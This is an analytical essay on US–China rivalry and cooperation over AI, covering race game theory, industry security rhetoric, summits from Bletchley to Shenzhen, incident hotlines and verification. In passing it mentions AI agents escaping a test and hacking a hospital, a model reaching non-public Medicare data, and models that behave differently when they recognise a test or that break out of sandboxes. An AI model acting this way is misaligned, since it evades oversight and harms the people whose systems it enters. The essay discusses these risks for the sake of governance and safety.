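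- **Loss of control.** A system able to defeat the world's armed forces would be catastrophic if nobody could control it. It could give a decisive advantage only if it improved very quickly, which would leave little time to make it safe.
- **Concentration of power.** The few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions, including the democracy they had set out to defend.

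A rival might hold back from attacking if it could steal the results, but then the American lead would disappear. It might also hold back because it expected to win, which would mean the race was dangerously close. Secrecy would not solve the problem, because the enormous data centres such a project needs would be hard to hide. Not everyone expects the threat of attack to lead to war. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which the threat of sabotage deters every state from trying to dominate through AI, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters attack.

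Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. They illustrate it with made-up payoffs, where higher numbers are better and the American payoff comes first. (Their printed table reverses the two unequal outcomes, so this version follows their explanation.)

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
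| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If *p* is the probability that China will hold back, the United States can expect 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is better when:

10*p* > 1 + *p*, so *p* > 1/9 ≈ 11%

On these numbers, the United States should hold back even if it trusts China very little, so Katzke and Futerman think imperfect inspections could be enough.

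The result depends heavily on how bad it would be to hold back alone. Katzke and Futerman assume that a state that did so would be at the mercy of its rival, which they describe as a worst-case outcome. If that outcome is worth −50 instead of 0, the United States needs to be about 86 per cent sure that China will hold back too. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a race is almost as bad as defeat, because it could end in war or loss of control. If a race is worth −45 to each side, the confidence needed falls to about 38 per cent. And if a leader thinks that winning alone would be better than mutual restraint, there is no trust dilemma, because that leader will want to race whatever the other side does.

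The dispute therefore depends on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence and how bad life would be under a rival that kept control of it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on the first question and assume that informed governments will see the danger, but leaders may not. Rendall and colleagues report that Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

The weakest practical step in *The Manhattan Trap* is the claim that inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI. The most capable models are commercial products that their makers also use for research on successors, and one data centre can support both uses.

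Katzke and Futerman also improve on Sears. Suppose American leaders think that developing superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. They also think that if they refrain, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will develop it, which they consider just as bad as losing control. They will go ahead, even though they fully understand the danger to humanity. But if they could reduce the chance of China developing it to 5 per cent, they would refrain for the same selfish reasons, without having to care more about humanity.

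### When national measures protect everyone

A government can reduce a common danger while trying to protect only its own country. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a state that worries about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. It might require companies to limit what their models will explain about dangerous pathogens, or require firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Other countries would benefit too, because an epidemic would spread across borders.

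A measure directed at a rival can also reduce a common danger. If the United States makes AI companies protect their models' weights from Chinese spies, criminals will also find the weights harder to steal. Governments share an interest in keeping very destructive abilities away from private groups, and none of them gains from an AI system that nobody can control. National action can also come before a treaty, as it did when Nixon gave up biological weapons before states negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention.

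This argument works well for dangers that threaten every state in much the same way, but less well for hacking, because a government that discovers a new kind of attack may prefer to keep it for use against its enemies. Secrecy is another difficulty. A laboratory can guard its weights and still publish its safety research, but security officials may want to classify both.

What officials fear therefore matters more than whether they talk about the nation or humanity. A government that fears an AI-designed epidemic will probably take precautions that also help other countries, while one that mainly fears falling behind a rival may remove precautions at home to save time.

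### Security in humanity's name

The language of human survival can do harm. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, respond to a paper in which Sears proposed making humanity's survival the aim of security policy. They point out that somebody has to decide what humanity needs and who may act for it, and that this is likely to be powerful states and a small group of security experts. They add that governments have often used violence in the name of humanity or civilisation, sometimes against people they did not regard as fully human.

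Hobson and Corry also worry about combining the urgency of a threat with the breadth of a risk. Emergency measures against a threat can end because it is fairly specific, but risks are everywhere, so emergency measures against all of them might never end. Their main example is a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considered whether a world with cheap and extremely destructive technologies would need constant surveillance of everyone.

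The Baruch Plan supports part of this warning, since the Soviet Union saw its appeal to humanity as a cover for an American bid for dominance. Much of the world could be similarly suspicious of a proposal to let only a few trusted countries build advanced AI.

But Hobson and Corry offer a warning rather than evidence about AI policy, and governments have expanded their powers at least as readily in the name of the nation. Their argument is a reason to ask who would run any global system and how others could challenge it, though it does not show that such a system would be worse than an unrestrained race.

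### Why companies talk about a race

AI companies have presented AI in both ways. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In July 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in the *Washington Post* that the United States had to stay ahead of authoritarian governments, and called for large investments in data centres and other infrastructure.

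Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, suggests several motives for the change. Companies may want to avoid regulation, win public money or become the government's preferred partner. Their investors may also own businesses that profit from international tension. She accepts that some executives sincerely believe that whoever leads in AI will dominate, and she agrees that the technology is too powerful to let rivals get ahead. But she objects that Chinese leaders can read the same articles and, if they believe them, have reason to speed up or even attack the supply of advanced chips in Taiwan.

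Companies benefit when legislators see AI as a national security matter. Congress can weigh a safety rule's drawbacks against its benefits when it discusses an ordinary product, but if members think the country's survival is at stake, almost any delay looks irresponsible. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how leading companies adopted security language when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. Amazon, for example, told officials that policies favouring "technological dynamism and open markets" would best serve both economic and national security interests.

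It is less clear that the companies changed the government's mind. Trump had revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, about two months before the companies submitted their advice. The companies may have chosen arguments they knew he would like. A self-interested claim can also be true, and a company that sincerely feared China would say many of the same things as one that only wanted fewer rules.

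A better test is whether a company accepts security measures that cost it money. Nvidia argued that selling chips to China made the United States safer, but those sales also benefited Nvidia. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, and both would help Meta. Anthropic gave up some sales when it withheld Mythos from the public, so its warnings about hacking deserve somewhat more weight, though the decision also advertised how capable the model was.

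Describing AI development as a race can also lead companies to lose their independence. Werner recalls that when physics became a matter of national survival, the American government told many physicists to comply or step aside. In 2025, Anthropic and other companies used national security arguments in their advice on the Action Plan. The following year, the government used its national security powers to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and interrupt sales of its best models.

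## Cooperation on AI between rival states

The American and Chinese governments have negotiated over AI since 2023 while restricting each other's access to chips, minerals and technology. They have agreed on little so far, and some of that is known only from one side's account.

### From Bletchley to Washington

In November 2023 Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. China joined the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and said they would study shared risks together, but did not bind themselves to any specific action.

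Later that month Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but published no joint statement. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. Even so, each government co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly that year.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An American official had publicly urged China and Russia to say this six months earlier, which may have helped bring it about. The statement required little of either government, since neither had announced plans to let a computer decide, and neither can check that the other is complying.

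Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a new round of talks in Beijing in May 2026, a month after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials in both countries. The two governments gave few details, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). They announced more when Xi visited Washington in September. Their nearly identical statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promise a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, another exchange in November and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

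Unlike the other government's statement, the American one calls AI "super intelligence" throughout, which is the Trump administration's preferred name for it. If American officials ever use the term only for the most advanced systems, the two governments could disagree about which incidents the channel covers.

| Date | What the two governments did | Status |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Signed the Bletchley Declaration | Joint text, not binding |
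| May 2024 | Held talks in Geneva | No joint statement |
| November 2024 | Affirmed human control over nuclear weapons | Both leaders' commitment, with no means of checking |
| May 2026 | Agreed to new talks | Promise to meet |
| September 2026 | Agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel | Matching statements, but no formal agreement |
| November 2026 | Discussed "minimum guardrails" and human involvement in military action | American officials' accounts |

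### What happened in November 2026

On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue between the United States and China. He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the United States issued its rule on remote access to chips. China News Service reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman objected to closed and exclusive groups when asked about a separate American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains.

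Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Trump told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Because the guardrails are undefined, the agreement doesn't commit either government to any specific measure.

The next day Bessent announced a more specific agreement, which he describes in three ways in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He says first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and finally that neither side should launch a major operation without a human. A warship's gun that automatically shoots down an incoming missile would violate the first version but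 probably not the other two.

All three versions go further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called in Shenzhen for keeping AI under human control, which is consistent with Bessent's account. But without an agreed text, it is hard to say what either country has promised.

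It is also unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but accounts of the summit do not describe a separate session where officials exchanged testing methods. The firm commitments are therefore still the ones made in September, to hold a dialogue and to create a channel.

### How an incident channel would work

Suppose that an American company's AI agents escape from a test and start breaking into a Chinese hospital's computers. To officials in Beijing, this could look like an attack by the US government. A prompt warning could prevent a dangerous mistake, but several people would have to act first:

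1. The company notices what its agents are doing and tells the American government.
2. American officials decide that the incident is serious enough to report.
3. They send a warning to a Chinese office that somebody staffs day and night, with details that help the hospital block the intrusion.
4. Chinese officials decide whether to believe the warning and how to respond.

Very little of this is settled, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) explains.

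| Question | What officials have said | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | Either government can warn the other | Which office runs the channel; how quickly companies must tell their own government |
| What triggers a report? | A serious incident involving a country's own models | What counts as serious; whether near misses count; who reports misuse of a model that anyone can download |
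| What follows? | Nothing specific | Whether the other side must reply, share evidence or hold back from retaliating |

Governments can only warn each other about AI incidents they know of, so a hotline between them would be useless if companies took months to report them. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

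The trigger for notification is harder to define for AI incidents than it was for nuclear accidents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. Both knew what a nuclear explosion was, but AI agents misbehave in many small ways. A low threshold would therefore produce many trivial warnings, while a high one might leave the channel unused when it was needed. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

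Governments also have reasons to keep quiet. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986 until a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Five months later, states adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Radiation revealed roughly where the accident had happened, but investigators may never find out which system caused an AI intrusion, so a government that expects to escape blame has little reason to admit responsibility.

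A crisis hotline helps only if both sides answer it. Operators on the Washington–Moscow hotline, set up in 1963, tested it every hour. But when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. At the September summit, the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This work could matter as much as the AI channel, because an intrusion that looks like an attack would quickly involve the armed forces.

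Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting with "selective sharing" of limited information, partly about incidents that are already public (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). This seems a good way to work out a threshold for reporting incidents, because officials could compare which of those incidents each side would have reported, without revealing anything new.

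### Three tests for shared research

Officials who want to share more than warnings need to know which technical work is safe to do with a rival. Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) took up this question in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They argue that the risk depends on the kind of research, and they ask whether cooperation could:

- advance dangerous capabilities, especially the rival's;
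- expose sensitive information;
- give the rival an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" concludes that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation. The criteria are whether working together could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a rival opportunities to cause harm. By these criteria, the risks of cooperating on verification are very different from the risks of cooperating on tests for dangerous capabilities.

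Verification researchers look for ways to confirm what somebody is doing with AI, such as whether a data centre has trained a model larger than an agreement allows. Rival states can cooperate on this research with fairly little risk of advancing each other's AI capabilities, because a method of checking a training run does not make the model any better. Researchers can also develop the method on small public models without exposing secrets. The risk grows when inspectors use it in a real data centre, where they might learn about customers or designs. Monitoring equipment could also contain a hidden transmitter. Both countries could reduce that danger by designing the equipment together and taking randomly chosen units apart.

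Sharing the questions and results of tests for dangerous AI abilities, such as finding software flaws or helping someone make a pathogen, is risky for rival states. A developer could use a good hacking test to train a model to hack better. The results would show a rival what a country's best models can do, and the biological questions might contain knowledge that no government wants to spread. A rival could also study the tests to learn which attacks they fail to detect.

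Some testing methods are much safer to share than the tests themselves. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. He also mentions sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep a model from reaching other computers. Both countries would benefit if neither's models escaped. But detailed plans of a particular sandbox could help someone break out of it, so it would be better to start by sharing general designs. Bessent's phrase "best practices" could cover harmless methods or very sensitive ones.

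### Locks for nuclear weapons

The United States shared nuclear safety knowledge with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Nobody could arm the weapons without the code. That December John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the locks in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear of them. American officials wanted Soviet weapons to be harder to set off without permission, because the United States was their most likely target.

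Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues in *Keep your enemies safer* that helping a rival secure its nuclear weapons is easier when the technology is simple enough to pass on as a general idea. More complex devices require engineers to work together closely, which risks exposing the weapon's design. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million since 2001 helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, but had decided not to share the locks used on American weapons. Pakistani officials feared that American locks might contain a secret switch to disable their weapons. Each side's concern corresponds to one of Bucknall and colleagues' tests.

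The comparison with AI fails in an important way, because methods of controlling a model often make it more useful, whereas a lock makes a bomb safer without making its explosion any larger. Training on people's judgements of a model's answers, for example, began partly as safety research and helped turn language models into commercial products. A rival that sincerely wants safety advice may therefore also gain capabilities from it. The comparison holds better for sandboxes and for guarding model weights.

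AI companies, unlike the owners of nuclear weapons, are mostly private and compete with one another. A government that wants to share their safety methods will often have to persuade them to disclose trade secrets.

### Checking without revealing everything

Rivals have been able to check each other's compliance with past security agreements without much trust. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while each other's inspectors watched. Inspectors also stayed outside one missile plant in each country for 13 years, checking vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, so they did not need to see everything inside the plant.

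Technical cooperation can also come before agreement on the rules. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try out ways of checking a 1974 treaty that limited the size of tests. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990. From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and international experts worked on instruments that would examine the plutonium in a sealed container and display only a pass or a fail. The experts showed that inspectors could check a weapon part without learning its design, but governments never used the instruments in an agreement.

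James Andrew Lewis, a former American negotiator with China, doubts that arms control suits AI yet. He said at the same Brookings discussion that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. AI is also harder to inspect than missiles, which inspectors can count. A model's weights fit on a portable drive, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

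Chips are easier to count. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the weights they are working on. Inspectors could later compare these records with the developer's account of its training. Suppose that a company secretly spends 1 per cent of its computing time on a banned project, and that inspectors can recognise the project whenever they check the right period. If they check 300 periods at random, their chance of catching it is:

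1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

With only 50 checks the chance is about 40 per cent. The calculation assumes that inspectors know about every chip. Chips in a secret data centre would not be in the sample, so inspectors would also need records of chip sales and ways to find undeclared sites. Smuggling has already made the sales records for China unreliable.

### The objection that talks help the rival

Critics of cooperation fear that American officials will give away more than they learn, or that China will use talks to delay controls while its companies catch up. The fear is reasonable, since the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the treaty banning such weapons.

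Some former American officials reply that talks serve national security even if the two sides agree on nothing. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in July 2026 that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going", Chow reports. Chu added that a country cannot understand its rival's vulnerabilities, much less exploit them, if it cuts itself off.

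Her reply is a good answer to people who think only China would learn something. It is less helpful for building trust, because Chinese officials can read it too. If they believe Americans attend to find weaknesses to exploit, they will say less. She also assumes that American negotiators are at least as good at gathering information as Chinese ones, which outsiders cannot easily judge.

The evidence so far suggests that the talks have not delayed American restrictions. The prospect of meeting Xi did not stop the United States from tightening its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit. Chinese companies have also been catching up by other means. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3 per cent behind American ones on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. As the gap narrows, Chinese companies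 are likely to gain less from a conversation about testing, though a small leak could matter more in a close race.

### Proposals for keeping room

One option is to keep export controls narrow and give them review dates. If a control expires unless officials renew it, its supporters have to make their case again. The American satellite rules had no such date, and Congress took 15 years to change them. But controls are hard to keep narrow. Biden's officials promised a "small yard" with a "high fence", yet they added more chips, machines and countries almost every year. A review date can also become leverage in negotiations, as happened when the United States extended its suspension of the rule on blacklisted companies' subsidiaries by only two months. Reviews would work better if the law required evidence on set questions, such as whether foreign products had made the control useless.

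**Exemptions for safety research.** The United States has already let its companies share some technology with Huawei in standards bodies, and published research is generally free of export controls. A new exemption would therefore matter mainly for unpublished work and access to models. The June 2026 order against Anthropic would have kept the company's foreign employees from testing its models' safety as well as from improving the models. A general exemption for "safety" would be easy to abuse, because companies could call almost any research safety work. A list of permitted activities, chosen using Bucknall and colleagues' tests, would be safer, though officials would have to update it often.

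**Channels insulated from trade disputes.** China and the United States held their first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). This arrangement gives AI the attention of senior officials, but a quarrel over tariffs or chip sales could interrupt the talks. A promise to insulate them may not survive a crisis, since China has suspended other talks with the United States over Taiwan, including those on climate in 2022 and arms control in 2024. A more realistic approach would be for technical staff to keep the incident channel running even when political talks stop. Unofficial talks can also help to fill the gaps. *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026) discusses one such series on AI and national security, in which Edelman took part for seven years.

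**Demonstrations of restraint.** A government can limit itself first and invite others to follow. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar Soviet cuts within days. In 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. Other countries could easily see whether it kept this promise, because such tests scatter debris in orbit. Many countries supported the idea, but China and Russia voted against a UN resolution on it. Restraint in AI is harder to see, and a government that held back alone could fall behind. A government might begin with steps that are useful even if nobody follows, such as letting foreign experts observe how it tests models for loss of control.

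The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree that humans must always control AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes the United States and China, and Burnham's main principle is close to what Bessent says their leaders have already accepted for major military action.

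The United States and China could both still refuse to sign. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "strong regulations that seek to control and suppress" the technology. China prefers the United Nations as the main forum for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A vague statement about human control would probably be the easiest for Britain to get both governments to support, but it would repeat much of what they have already said. A shared definition of a reportable incident would be more useful, though less impressive, because the US–China channel does not have one and an escaped AI agent could just as easily attack a computer in a third country.
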